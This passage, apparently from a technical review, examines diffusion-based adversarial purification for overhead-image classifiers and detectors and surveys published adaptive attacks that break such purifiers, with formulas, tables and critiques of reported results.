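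Chen and Wei ran an adaptive attack, but only on a sign classifier. Accuracy was 88.0 to 89.4 percent under BPDA, compared with 92.9 percent when the attack targeted the classifier alone. The BPDA attack was probably weak, because local gradients smoothing kept 68.5 to 77.4 percent accuracy under it, whereas Chiang and colleagues had reduced that defense to 14 percent or less on ImageNet by differentiating through it. An attacker could also differentiate through most of Chen and Wei's purifier.

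For object detection, they tested YOLOv4 on 50 images cropped so that the signs filled more of the frame. Patches lowered mAP from 0.89 to between 0.18 and 0.25, and the purifier raised it to between 0.44 and 0.51. None of these patches were designed to defeat the purifier. Xue and colleagues report a much fuller recovery, but on a different task, with a retrained detector and a single class of object.

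A locator that learns from examples also depends on the patches in its training set. Chen and Wei trained theirs on images from the attacks they tested, and report that protection drops sharply when a patch has an unfamiliar shape or smoother edges. They also expect the method to work less well on large images with small targets, which includes most overhead imagery.

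## Diffusion purification of remote-sensing images

Diffusion purification redraws the whole image, so unlike a patch locator, it does not have to find the attack first. It adds enough random noise to obscure the attack, then uses a generative model to remove the noise. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) introduced this method for image classifiers in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* and called it DiffPure. A later survey, *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), describes it as the canonical diffusion-based defense for images. Yu, Xu and Ghamisi (2023) adapted it to overhead imagery in *Universal Adversarial Defense in Remote Sensing Based on Pre-trained Denoising Diffusion Models*. Their purifier, UAD-RS, protects networks for scene classification and semantic segmentation, but they did not test it on detectors that draw bounding boxes.

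### Adding noise and removing it

A diffusion model trains on noisy copies of ordinary images. Let $x$ be an image with pixel values scaled to run from −1 to 1, and let $\epsilon$ be Gaussian noise, an independent random number for each pixel value with mean 0 and variance 1. The forward step mixes the two:

$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\epsilon.$$

$a_t$ is the share of the signal's variance that remains after $t$ steps. It falls from almost 1 at the first step to almost 0 at the last, which is often step 1,000. A network $\epsilon_\theta$ learns to predict the noise from the noisy image $x_t$ and the step number $t$ by minimizing $\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\rVert^2$. Training uses no attacked images or labels, so one trained model can serve any classifier or detector that works on the same kind of image.

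The reverse process removes the noise in small steps:

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\beta_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{\beta_t}{\sqrt{1-a_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\right) + \sigma_t z.$$

Here $\beta_t$ is the variance of the noise that step $t$ of the forward process adds, so $a_t$ is the product of $1-\beta_s$ over all steps $s$ up to $t$. Each reverse step subtracts a little of the predicted noise and adds a smaller amount of fresh noise, $\sigma_t z$. To generate a new image, the model starts from pure noise at the last step. A purifier instead uses the forward formula to add noise to the attacked image $x'$ up to a moderate step $t^*$, then runs the reverse steps from there. Nie and colleagues use a continuous-time version of this process.

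The fresh noise used in diffusion purification avoids the blur that squared error causes in an autoencoder. If a hidden pixel is equally likely to be white or black, the autoencoder outputs gray, while a perfect diffusion model outputs white or black with equal probability. The diffusion model's expected squared error is twice as high, but each output looks like a real image. This can help or hurt a detector, because the model may restore a half-erased car in sharp detail or replace it with equally sharp road.

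### Why the noise level matters

On a scale from −1 to 1, one unit is 127.5 gray levels. With $a = 0.9$, the noise has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.1} \approx 0.316$, or about 40 gray levels, and every pixel value is multiplied by $\sqrt{0.9} \approx 0.95$. The table shows the effect on a perturbation of 8 gray levels and on a car that differs from the road by 40 gray levels.

| Share kept, $a$ | Noise, standard deviation | Perturbation | Car against road |
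|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 13 | 8.0 | 39.8 |
| 0.90 | 40 | 7.6 | 37.9 |
| 0.50 | 90 | 5.7 | 28.3 |

At $a = 0.9$ the noise is five times as large as the perturbation in any single pixel, but also slightly larger than the contrast of the car. Whether the model can restore the car depends on how many pixels the car covers. At 0.3 m per pixel, it measures 15 by 6 pixels, or 90 in total. The noise averaged over 90 pixels has a standard deviation of 40.3/√90 ≈ 4.2 levels, so the car stands out by nearly nine standard deviations. At 1 m per pixel, the same car covers about 8 pixels and stands out by only 2.7 standard deviations. Noise alone produces a bright spot that strong in several hundred places in an image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, so the model has little basis for distinguishing cars from noise.

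The same arithmetic applies to the attack, so smooth changes survive better than fine ones, as with JPEG. A perturbation whose sign alternates from pixel to pixel averages out and looks like more noise. But the noise averaged over a 32-by-32-pixel area has a standard deviation of only 1.3 levels. If the attacker brightens that area by 8 levels, the change is about six standard deviations, and the model will probably keep it as a real difference in brightness.

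Nie and colleagues prove two theorems about this trade-off. The first concerns the distribution of clean images and the distribution of attacked images. As the forward process adds noise to both, their Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, never increases. It doesn't follow that a particular attacked image loses its effect at a particular noise level. The second theorem limits how far the purified image $\hat x$ can be from the clean image $x$. In terms of $a$, it states that with high probability

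$$\lVert \hat x - x\rVert \le \lVert \delta\rVert + \sqrt{\tfrac{1-a}{a}}\;C + \tfrac12 \ln\!\big(\tfrac1a\big)\,C_s,$$

where $\delta$ is the perturbation, $C$ is at least $\sqrt{2d}$ for an image with $d$ pixel values, and $C_s$ depends on how large the model's output can be. The last two terms grow as the noise increases, which is the reason to keep the noise low.

The bound is too loose to help choose a setting. At $a = 0.9$, its second term alone allows a root-mean-square error of 60 gray levels, far more than the attack causes. Its first term never falls below the size of the original perturbation, so the bound is smallest with no purification. The two theorems together make it plausible that an intermediate noise level works well, but a designer has to find it by experiment.

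### How UAD-RS chooses the noise level

Yu and colleagues trained a new diffusion model on each of four data sets, because the public models had been trained on everyday photographs and perform worse on overhead images. For scene classification they used UC Merced (UCM), with 2,100 images in 21 classes at 0.3 m per pixel, and the Aerial Image Dataset (AID), with 10,000 images in 30 classes at 0.5 to 8 m per pixel. For segmentation they used Vaihingen, with 33 aerial images at 0.09 m per pixel, and Zurich Summer, with 20 satellite images at 0.62 m per pixel.

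UAD-RS chooses the noise level by purifying 100 attacked images at each of twelve levels, from step 10 to step 120 of 1,000. Yu and colleagues used default settings for the model. If those settings include the usual schedule, in which $\beta_t$ rises evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02, the noise ranges from about 6 to 48 gray levels, and $a = 0.9$ falls near step 98.

UAD-RS then compares the purified images with clean ones. It does not compare pixels but the internal features of the network it is protecting, much as the guided denoiser of Liao and colleagues does in its training loss. The comparison uses the Fréchet inception distance. With $\mu$ for the mean of the features, $\Sigma$ for their covariance, and subscripts $p$ for purified and $c$ for clean, the standard formula is

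$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_p - \mu_c\rVert^2 + \mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma_p + \Sigma_c - 2(\Sigma_p\Sigma_c)^{1/2}\big).$$

For a single feature this reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. Suppose a feature has a mean of 5.0 and a standard deviation of 2.0 on clean images, and these invented values after purification:

| Noise level | Mean | Standard deviation | Distance |
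|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.0 | 2.0 | 4.00 |
| Medium | 4.5 | 1.8 | 0.29 |
| High | 3.5 | 1.0 | 3.25 |

At the low level, the attack still shifts the mean. At the high level, the purifier has removed much of the difference between scenes, so the spread shrinks. UAD-RS picks the medium level, which has the smallest distance, and uses it for the rest of the test set.

The distance is practical because it needs no labels, but this also means it can miss class errors. If the purifier turned some beaches into rivers and an equal number of rivers into beaches, the distribution of features could stay the same while every one of those images got the wrong label.

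A bigger problem is that the noise level is selected using samples of the attack that the purifier will face. Yu and colleagues state that UAD-RS purifies "without any information from the attacks", but this is true only of the diffusion model's training. An operator who doesn't know the attack would have to simulate one and hope that the same noise level suits the real one. The operator also has to purify ordinary images, which make up nearly all of the traffic, and a level tuned on attacked images may degrade them too much.

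### Accuracy under attack

Yu and colleagues tested four scene classifiers under seven attacks. Five use the classifier's gradient, including the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), its iterative version and the Carlini–Wagner attack. The other two, Mixup and Mixcut, are transfer attacks. Their images come from the public collection that Xu, Yu and Ghamisi had used earlier to test their task-guided denoiser.

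They compared UAD-RS with that denoiser and with Pix2Pix and PSGAN, two defenses based on generative adversarial networks, which train an image generator against a critic network. Pix2Pix gave little protection against the strong attacks. PSGAN combines purification with adversarial training, so it also changes the classifier. The table gives the ResNet-18 classifier's accuracy in percent, first on UCM and then on AID. The classifier's accuracy on clean images without a purifier is 96.4 percent on both datasets.

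| Attack | No defense | Task-guided denoiser | PSGAN | UAD-RS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 33.9 / 15.3 | 71.1 / 32.1 | 84.1 / 80.5 | 78.0 / 66.5 |
| Iterative FGSM | 0.0 / 0.0 | 63.4 / 27.7 | 38.8 / 61.3 | 66.5 / 56.4 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.0 / 0.0 | 64.1 / 28.7 | 40.2 / 60.9 | 66.9 / 57.3 |
| Mixup | 3.6 / 0.1 | 46.2 / 18.3 | 25.9 / 29.6 | 49.0 / 34.5 |

UAD-RS is much better than no defense and more consistent than its competitors, but it is not always the best. On UCM, it beats the task-guided denoiser by only about 3 points against the three stronger attacks in the table. On AID, PSGAN beats it in 11 of the 28 combinations of classifier and attack.

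Mixup, the transfer attack, lowers accuracy less than iterative FGSM when there is no purifier, but usually more when there is one. On UCM, iterative FGSM reduces ResNet-18's accuracy to 0 percent and Mixup reduces it to 3.6 percent. Purification raises these figures to 66.5 and 49.0 percent. Accuracy after purification is lower under Mixup in seven of the eight combinations of classifier and data set. Perhaps a pattern that fools many networks has a broader structure, which better survives the noise added during purification, or perhaps the Mixup perturbations are larger.

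On the segmentation sets, the table shows the percentage of pixels with the right label for two of the four networks.

| Data set and network | Clean, no purifier | Carlini–Wagner, none → UAD-RS | Mixup, none → UAD-RS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaihingen, U-Net | 84.2 | 17.9 → 66.9 | 24.5 → 56.8 |
| Vaihingen, PSPNet | 83.6 | 59.2 → 77.8 | 48.2 → 72.2 |
| Zurich, U-Net | 75.3 | 33.5 → 64.4 | 42.6 → 59.2 |
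| Zurich, PSPNet | 75.8 | 56.6 → 67.0 | 54.9 → 53.1 |

The purifier made the Mixup result in the last row worse. FCN-8s, another network tested on the Zurich images, also scored 2 points lower under Mixcut with the purifier on. Yu and colleagues warn that extremely bright pixels, which are common in the Zurich images, can cause uneven denoising.

Some of the published figures can't be right. The task-guided denoiser's Zurich results are identical to its Vaihingen results for every network and attack. One of them, an accuracy of 80.9 percent for PSPNet under attack, is higher than that network's clean accuracy of 75.8 percent on Zurich. The undefended results for one scene classifier, RegNetX, are also the same on UCM and AID. These errors make the Zurich comparison with the denoiser unusable, but they don't affect UAD-RS's own scores.

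### Clean images and unfamiliar images

Yu and colleagues report clean accuracy only without the purifier, so the effect of UAD-RS on clean accuracy is unknown. Its results under mild attacks give a rough idea, since a purified clean image should be at least as easy to classify as a purified attacked one. On Vaihingen, PSPNet labels 81.8 percent of pixels correctly after FGSM and purification, compared with 83.6 percent on clean images, so purification probably lowers clean accuracy there by less than 2 points. On AID, ResNet-18 reaches at most 69.3 percent after purification, 27 points below its clean accuracy. That gap surely comes in part from adversarial perturbations the purifier failed to remove, though damage from the purifier may also contribute.

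A purifier trained on one set of overhead images works less well on another. When Yu and colleagues purified attacked AID images with the model trained on UCM, accuracy was 3 to 21 points lower than with the model trained on AID, and 13 points lower on average, even though they retuned the noise level for this test.

Chen and Lu (2025), in *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses*, offer an explanation based on ordinary photographs. The reverse process pulls every image towards the diffusion model's training images. A classifier usually trains on images with altered colors and rotations, so it learns to tolerate them. Designers of diffusion models avoid such alterations because they want the models to generate natural images. The purifier may therefore change an unusual color that the classifier would have handled well. Overhead images vary in color with season, haze and sensor, so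 this could affect them too.

Chen and Lu also measured how closely purified ImageNet photographs match the originals. DiffPure reached a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 25.5 decibels, or a root-mean-square error of about 14 gray levels, which is more than the 8 levels by which many attacks may change each pixel. Their own purifier, a masked autoencoder rather than a diffusion model, reached 34.8 decibels, or about 5 levels. They compared purifiers mainly under attacks that ignore the purifier, so the better image quality is not evidence of resistance to adaptive attacks.

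Diffusion purification is also slow. *DBLP* (2025), which proposes a faster diffusion purifier, describes the many denoising steps of existing ones as prohibitively slow, and Yu and colleagues list running time among UAD-RS's limitations. Purifying from step 100 takes 100 passes through a large network. An image split into sixteen tiles therefore needs 1,600 passes before the detector runs, even if the model can process a whole tile at once.

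### What the attackers knew

Yu and colleagues computed the white-box attacks on each classifier alone and the transfer attacks on a substitute classifier. In both cases the attacker had no knowledge of UAD-RS. They do not describe any attack through the purifier.

They could have used the adjoint method, as Nie and colleagues did to attack DiffPure and the classifier together. The reverse process is differentiable, but it runs the network many times, and ordinary backpropagation stores the results of every run, so memory grows with the number of steps. The adjoint method computes the gradient by solving a second equation alongside the first and needs a constant amount of memory. Under this attack on ImageNet, DiffPure's accuracy was up to 7.68 points higher than that of the best adversarially trained classifiers in the comparison. Yu and colleagues cite this work but present the adjoint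 method as a way to combat adaptive attacks, although Nie and colleagues used it to carry them out.

DiffPure's own test did not settle how robust diffusion purifiers are. *DiffAttack* (2023) later reports successful attacks on them, and *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) recommends a more reliable way to test them. UAD-RS was tested against a much weaker attacker than even the one in the original DiffPure test, so its results do not establish a minimum accuracy under an adaptive attack.

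### A successor that also changes the classifier

The newest diffusion purifier for overhead images is Dual-Domain Adversarial Purification, from *Dual-Domain Adversarial Purification for Robust Remote Sensing Scene Classification* (2026). It addresses the error amplification that Liao and colleagues found in classifiers behind a denoiser. The defense works in two stages:

- A diffusion model restores the image. Its network filters spatial frequencies adaptively, to weaken the high frequencies in which the perturbation dominates while it keeps the structure of the scene.
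- The defense then intervenes in the classifier's early layers. A statistical model of normal responses measures how far the current image deviates from them, and the defense randomly switches off channels, with higher probability for those that are more vulnerable to attack.

The second stage needs no retraining, but it requires access to the classifier's internals, so this defense, unlike one that only purifies the input, would not work with a closed system.

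The paper's abstract claims consistent gains in robustness on UCM and AID across several classifiers and types of attack, with a favorable balance between clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. It gives no figures and doesn't mention attackers who know about the defense. Both stages resemble defenses that adaptive attackers have beaten before. Attackers can move a perturbation out of the high frequencies, as they have done against JPEG compression, and they have used EOT to defeat a defense that randomly switched off parts of a network. These precedents don't prove that the combination would fail.

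### Box detection and radar

Nobody appears to have published a test of a diffusion purifier on object detection in DOTA, DIOR, xView or VisDrone, the standard labeled sets of satellite, aerial and drone images. *DisPatch* (Ma, Aldeen and colleagues, 2025) uses diffusion models to defend object detectors in general against adversarial patches, which are too strong for moderate noise to obscure.

Scene classification results are a poor guide to how purification would affect object detection. If a purifier erases several cars from a parking lot, the image still shows a parking lot, but a detector would miss those cars. Segmentation is a closer comparison because cars are one of the six classes in Vaihingen. But cars cover so little of the ground that they hardly affect overall pixel accuracy, and Yu and colleagues report F1 only as an average over classes. Even a good result for cars in Vaihingen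 would be an optimistic guide to satellite images, because a car is 50 pixels long at 0.09 m per pixel and spans far fewer pixels in satellite images.

No diffusion purifier for radar images seems to have been published either. The closest work, *Scattering-guided class-irrelevant filtering for adversarially robust SAR automatic target recognition* (2026), uses a variational autoencoder, which encodes each image as a probability distribution and reconstructs it from a sample of that distribution. The method filters out information that does not help identify the target. On MSTAR, a public set of radar images of military vehicles, the paper reports over 90 percent accuracy under weak perturbations and over 60 percent under stronger ones. This task too is classification, since each image contains one vehicle and the model does not have to locate it.

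## Attacks that differentiate through diffusion purification

Several groups have attacked DiffPure, the original diffusion purifier, with gradients that pass through the purifier. All of them tested it on ordinary photographs, in front of image classifiers. Nie and colleagues, who introduced DiffPure, reported a robust accuracy (the share of attacked images still classified correctly) of about 71 percent on CIFAR-10. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) and *DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) later attacked the same purifier with better gradients. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) and *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) also purified each attacked image several times before scoring it.

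The table gives DiffPure's robust accuracy in percent. All results are for WideResNet-70-16 classifiers and attacks that change each pixel by at most 8 gray levels.

| Test | Gradient through the purifier | An image counts as robust if | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Adjoint method | one purification gives the right label | 71.3 |
| Lee and Kim | Surrogate process | one purification gives the right label | 51.1 |
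| Kang and colleagues | Checkpointing and intermediate losses | one purification gives the right label | 45.3 |
| Wang, Fu and colleagues | Selective averaging | all ten purifications do | 22.7 |
| Kassis and colleagues | Corrected checkpointing | all ten purifications do | 17.2 |
| Kassis and colleagues | Corrected checkpointing | the majority label of ten is right | 39.5 |

These attacks are slow, so the groups tested small samples, often 256 or 512 images, and differences of a few percentage points mean little. Kang and colleagues' results for DiffPure are all multiples of 1/64, which suggests they used only 64 images. The standard error would then be about 6 percentage points.

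### Getting a gradient through a hundred network runs

On CIFAR-10, DiffPure adds noise up to step 100 and removes it in about 100 reverse steps. If $r_t$ is the reverse step that turns $x_t$ into $x_{t-1}$, $J_t$ is its matrix of derivatives, and $\hat x$ is the purified image, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_{x'} L = \sqrt{a_{t^*}}\;J_{t^*}^{\top}\cdots J_2^{\top} J_1^{\top}\;\nabla_{\hat x} L(f(\hat x), y).$$

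Ordinary backpropagation through the reverse steps takes so much memory that Lee and Kim could fit at most 20 steps in 40 GB, even though CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide. The gradient is also a product of one Jacobian per step, so it may vanish or explode. If each step shrinks a change by 5 percent, 100 steps leave 0.6 percent of it, and if each step enlarges it by 5 percent, the change grows 132-fold. The purifier also adds fresh noise on every run, so the gradient differs from one run to the next.

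BPDA with an identity backward pass avoids differentiating through every denoising step, but it is a weak attack on diffusion purification. Lee and Kim found that DiffPure with a WideResNet-28-10 classifier had 81.5 percent robust accuracy under BPDA and 46.8 percent under an attack that used gradients through the purifier.

Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which is exact in theory. To save memory, it recomputes the intermediate images by running the purifier's numerical solver in reverse instead of storing them, which introduces errors. For example, if one solver step shrinks a pixel value by 10 percent and the reverse step enlarges it by 10 percent, the result is 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99 of the original. After 100 steps in each direction, the recovered value is $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$ of the original. The attacker then computes derivatives at images that differ from the ones the purifier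 produced.

Lee and Kim measured the effect by running the same attack with both gradients. DiffPure kept 74.4 percent accuracy under attack with the adjoint method and 46.8 percent with their alternative. They found the same problem with SODEF, a defense that does not use diffusion but whose designers had also relied on the adjoint method. SODEF kept 57.8 percent with that method, more than the 53.7 percent of the classifier alone, but only 49.3 percent with full backpropagation, so the defense had made the classifier weaker.

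Lee and Kim's alternative, the surrogate process, works because a diffusion model can remove the same total amount of noise in many small steps or a few large ones. The attacker backpropagates through a version with, for example, five steps and tests the resulting image on the real purifier. The gradient is approximate, but it comes from images close to those the real purifier produces. Lee and Kim also found that AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that Nie and colleagues had used, is poorly suited to random purifiers. Accuracy was 63.6 percent under AutoAttack and 46.8 percent under plain repeated gradient steps, with gradients averaged over 20 random draws.

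### Checkpointing and losses on intermediate steps

Kang and colleagues used a form of checkpointing to make backpropagation through the full purifier feasible. The attack runs the purifier once and stores only the intermediate images. It then works backwards through the reverse steps. At each one, it reruns the network on the stored image, computes that step's derivatives, multiplies them into the gradient and frees the memory. This requires one extra network run per step. Memory use stayed nearly constant up to 1,000 steps, whereas the direct method could not reach 30 on the same graphics card.

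They addressed vanishing gradients with an additional loss. If $x_t$ is the image at noise level $t$ while the purifier adds noise, and $\tilde x_t$ is the image at the same level while it removes noise, the attack also maximizes

$$L_{\mathrm{dev}} = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\alpha(t)\,d(x_t, \tilde x_t)\big],$$

where $d$ is a distance and $\alpha(t)$ a weight. This pushes the reverse process off course at many levels at once, and the early levels receive a gradient that has not passed through every later step. Losses at levels spread over the whole process worked better than losses at one end only. The table compares the complete attack with the adjoint attack on DiffPure, in percent.

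| Data set and classifier | Limit per pixel | Adjoint attack | DiffAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 8 levels | 70.6 | 46.9 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 4 levels | 82.8 | 71.9 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 4 levels | 40.9 | 28.1 |
| ImageNet, DeiT-S | 4 levels | 43.2 | 32.8 |

Later tests suggest that checkpointing mattered more than the intermediate loss. *ADBM* (2024) used checkpointing, many random draws and ordinary gradient steps, and reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to 45.8 percent. When Kassis and colleagues added the intermediate loss to their own exact gradients, it made no difference against DiffPure on CIFAR-10 and weakened the attack by 9 points on ImageNet with DeiT-S. Vanishing gradients were probably a smaller obstacle than people had assumed.

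The faulty adjoint gradient would also have passed a common check for gradient masking, which is whether gradient-free attacks outperform gradient-based ones. In Kang and colleagues' tests, two gradient-free attacks left DiffPure with about 83 percent accuracy, compared with 70.6 percent under the adjoint attack. An attack can therefore outperform gradient-free attacks and still miss about half of the images that it would break with a better gradient.

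### When averaged gradients cancel

EOT assumes that one perturbation can fool most of the purifications it averages over. Wang, Fu and colleagues argue that diffusion purifiers often violate this assumption. Suppose that the perturbation is a single number $r$. The attacker's objective is $1-(r-1)^2$ for 60 percent of the random draws and $1-(r+1)^2$ for the other 40 percent, and the perturbation fools a draw when that draw's objective exceeds 0.5. The average objective peaks at $r = 0.2$, where the two objectives are 0.36 and −0.44, so the perturbation fools no draws. An attacker who ignores the smaller group and chooses $r = 1$ fools 60 percent of them.

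DiffHammer searches for the larger group automatically. At each step it purifies the image ten times, estimates which of the ten results a single perturbation could fool, and gives those results more weight in the gradient. It combines the classifier's gradients at the ten purified images and backpropagates the combination through only one purification, which makes each step about ten times faster. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8 levels, DiffPure's accuracy per purification was 52.7 percent under ordinary averaging and 42.5 percent under DiffHammer.

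The evidence for this explanation is weaker than it appears from those figures. When Kassis and colleagues reran DiffHammer with their corrected gradients, it beat ordinary averaging by 3 images out of 256 against DiffPure. It did clearly worse than averaging against GDMP, which guides the purification towards the input image. Some of the cancellation may have come from errors in the gradients.

### Several tries against a random purifier

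A random purifier may fail on one run and succeed on the next with the same attacked image. If each purification fails with probability $p$, the chance that all of $M$ attempts fail to fool the system is $(1-p)^M$, as Wang, Fu and colleagues point out. The defender can use repetition too, by purifying the image several times and taking the majority label. For ten purifications and only two possible labels, the results are:

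| Chance that one purification fails | Image survives all ten tries | Majority label is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82% | about 0% |
| 20% | 11% | 0.6% |
| 60% | 0.01% | 63% |

Average accuracy over images can hide the risk from repeated attempts. Suppose two purifiers each have 50 percent accuracy on a single try. If the first always fails on the same half of the images, its accuracy stays at 50 percent however often the attacker tries. If the second fails half the time on every image, an image has only about a one in a thousand chance of surviving ten tries. Against DiffPure, the outcome varied between purifications for 46 percent of attacked images. Wang, Fu and colleagues also prove that an unbiased estimate of robustness to $M$ tries requires at least $M$ purifications of each image. Most earlier tests purified the final image only once.

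The stricter score also counts mistakes that occur without an attack. Only 76.6 percent of unattacked images got the right label in all ten purifications, compared with 91.0 percent for a single one. DiffHammer's 22.7 percent should therefore be compared with 76.6 percent, since the purifier's own randomness accounts for about 14 points of the drop from 91.0 percent.

How many tries the attacker gets depends on the application. Wang, Fu and colleagues consider logins, where one success is enough and the system may block the user after ten failures. Kassis and colleagues add the example of spam filters, which allow any number of attempts. They recommend the majority vote as the defender's standard procedure, although it multiplies the computation needed for an already slow purifier.

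### Errors in the attack code

Kassis and colleagues report faults in all earlier checkpointing code for these attacks. Sometimes a rounding difference in a software library could make the network run at slightly different noise levels when the attack recomputed a step. Other code averaged too few random draws or left out part of the gradient. After corrections, DiffPure's accuracy over ten tries fell from 33.8 to 15.6 percent under DiffAttack and from 22.7 to 10.2 percent under DiffHammer. With a single purification, the corrected attack left accuracy at 48.1 percent. This was no better than Lee and Kim's approximate gradient, but it took 10 attack steps instead of 200.

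The largest correction was to the result for MimicDiffusion, which starts from pure noise and uses the input image only to guide the reverse process. The guidance is a gradient, so an attacker has to differentiate a gradient, which standard software does not do by default. The original test therefore had no useful gradient and reported 92.7 percent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. With the missing derivatives restored, a majority vote over 128 purifications classified 25.8 percent of images correctly, and only 2.7 percent were classified correctly after every purification. The 2.7 percent figure is less informative, because a purifier that fails just 3 percent of the time would score about 2 percent.

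On ImageNet, when an attack changed pixel values by up to 4 levels, DiffPure's majority vote over eight purifications was right for 29.7 to 32.8 percent of images, depending on the classifier. Without an attack, it was right for about 77 percent.

Kassis and colleagues also prove a theorem about why such attacks work. The diffusion network's output at each step depends on the attacked image, so an attacker with exact gradients can search for inputs that make the diffusion model itself produce an image the classifier gets wrong. This contradicts designers' earlier assumption that a diffusion model always pulls an image back towards natural ones. The theorem describes what the attack optimizes but does not guarantee that it succeeds, so the evidence of success comes from the experiments.

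### Smooth changes

The majority vote still protected a good share of images against attacks that limit the change to each pixel. Kassis and colleagues argue that such attacks mostly produce fine noise, which the purifier's own noise easily masks. They therefore adapted an attack on image watermarks that makes smooth changes. It passes the image through a chain of blurring filters with different weights at every pixel, and optimizes those weights together with a direct change to the image. It limits LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look to people, rather than the change per pixel. The limit is set at a level of difference that earlier work had found hard to notice.

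Against this attack, DiffPure with a majority vote kept 3.1 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0 percent on ImageNet. Putting an adversarially trained classifier behind the purifier did not help, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 0.8 percent. These results are not comparable with those at 8 gray levels because this attack may change individual pixels by more. *TARO* (2026) reports the same weakness in two other diffusion purifiers, which both fell to 0.0 percent accuracy under the same attack. It also reports that its own purifier held up much better, but MimicDiffusion's history is a reason to wait for an independent test.

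### Redesigned purifiers

Guidance towards the input image helps the purifier preserve the content, but it also gives the attacked image another way to influence the output. Lee and Kim tested GDMP without guidance and with two kinds of it, on CIFAR-10 with pixel changes of up to 8 levels. The figures are accuracies in percent.

| Guidance | Clean | BPDA | Gradient through the purifier |
|---|---|---|---|
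| None | 87.7 | 75.2 | 38.4 |
| Squared error | 90.0 | 75.6 | 24.1 |
| Structural similarity | 93.8 | 74.0 | 6.9 |

Guidance would look better in a test with BPDA alone, since it raises clean accuracy and barely changes robustness, but the stronger attack reverses that conclusion. *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) calls Lee and Kim's conclusion a misunderstanding, because guided and unguided purifiers perform best at different settings.

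Their own method, random sampling, increases the randomness by replacing all the noise in the image with fresh noise at each reverse step, whereas an ordinary step keeps some of the existing noise. In their tests with averaged gradients, robust accuracy rose steadily with the share of fresh noise, and they claim an advantage of more than 20 points over earlier purifiers. Part of this gain may come from making the attacker's gradient harder to estimate. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) gave the attacker the purifier's random numbers in advance, and concluded that diffusion purifiers rely on randomness to evade effective attacks and cannot remove the perturbation. If so, additional randomness offers little protection against an attacker with enough random draws or enough tries.

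Other designs change how much noise the purifier adds. Lee and Kim purify in eight rounds, with little noise in the early rounds and more in the later ones, and combine ten runs. This raised robust accuracy with WideResNet-28-10 from 46.8 to 55.8 percent, still below the 66.0 percent of a good adversarially trained classifier with no purifier. It also takes 4,700 network passes per image. *Purify++* (2023) uses a type of diffusion that adds noise without shrinking the signal. In its tests on handwritten digits, this made robustness depend much less on the noise level. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) chooses the noise level for each image from the diffusion model's response to it. *Divide and Conquer* (Pei, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) adds strong noise only where the classifier's internal responses are strongest. Its adaptive attacks used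 the surrogate process, so an attack with exact gradients might succeed more often.

The remaining approach is to train the purifier on attacked images. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* mixes adversarial perturbations into the diffusion model's training, and *ADBM* trains a model to turn noisy attacked images back into clean ones. Both report better robustness. But the designer must choose an attack to train against, and avoiding that choice was one of diffusion purification's main attractions. The smooth attack's success against an adversarially trained classifier suggests that the choice matters.

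Adding DiffPure to an adversarially trained classifier can make it less robust. Under Lee and Kim's attack, one such classifier's accuracy fell from 69.0 percent without the purifier to 58.2 percent with it. Wang, Fu and colleagues also found that purification usually weakened these classifiers, although Nie and colleagues had earlier found that the combination helped.

### What carries over to overhead detectors

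Nobody appears to have published an attack of this kind on a detector for overhead images. Wang, Fu and colleagues note that other tasks may need their own attack designs. The discussion below is therefore inference from the classifier results.

The gradient calculation should carry over directly to detectors, because only the loss changes. Storage is manageable. A color tile of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels takes about 12.6 MB at four bytes per value, so 100 intermediate images take 1.3 GB. The main difficulty is time, because an attack with 100 steps and ten random draws per step runs the diffusion network at least 100,000 times for one tile, compared with 100 times for the defender. But an attacker who wants to hide one car has to attack only the tile that contains it, while the defender has to purify every tile of every image.

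Purification for a detector has to preserve many objects at once, which limits how much noise it can add. Kang and colleagues found that purifiers that add little noise are easier to attack, and Lee and Kim found that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose with more noise until about diffusion step 200. That much noise may erase a car of a few dozen pixels, although an object that fills the frame can survive it. Setting the noise low enough to preserve the smallest cars would probably give less protection than the classifier results suggest.

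Small objects are also vulnerable to smooth changes. For example, if a car is 40 gray levels brighter than the road, an attacker can cut the contrast to 24 by darkening the car by 8 levels and brightening the road around it by 8. This change has the same shape as the car, so it doesn't resemble the noise that the purifier removes. With noise at $a = 0.9$ and a resolution of 0.3 m per pixel, the car then stands out from the noise by 5.4 standard deviations instead of 8.9, which is still enough for the purifier to restore it. At 1 m per pixel, it stands out by only 1.6 instead of 2.7, and the purifier may well redraw the car as road. This attack needs no gradient, and an optimized one should do at least as well.

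Repeated tries could help the defender of a detector more than the attacker, because someone who wants to hide a parked car from a drone has to succeed in every frame. If the attack still hides the car after purification 60 percent of the time, independently in each frame, the car stays hidden through ten frames with a probability of only 0.6 percent. The operator of a satellite can get a similar benefit from a single image by purifying it several times and keeping every box that appears in any run, though this also produces more false alarms. The benefit depends on the outcome varying from run to run, so an attack that hides the car in nearly every run would defeat this defense.

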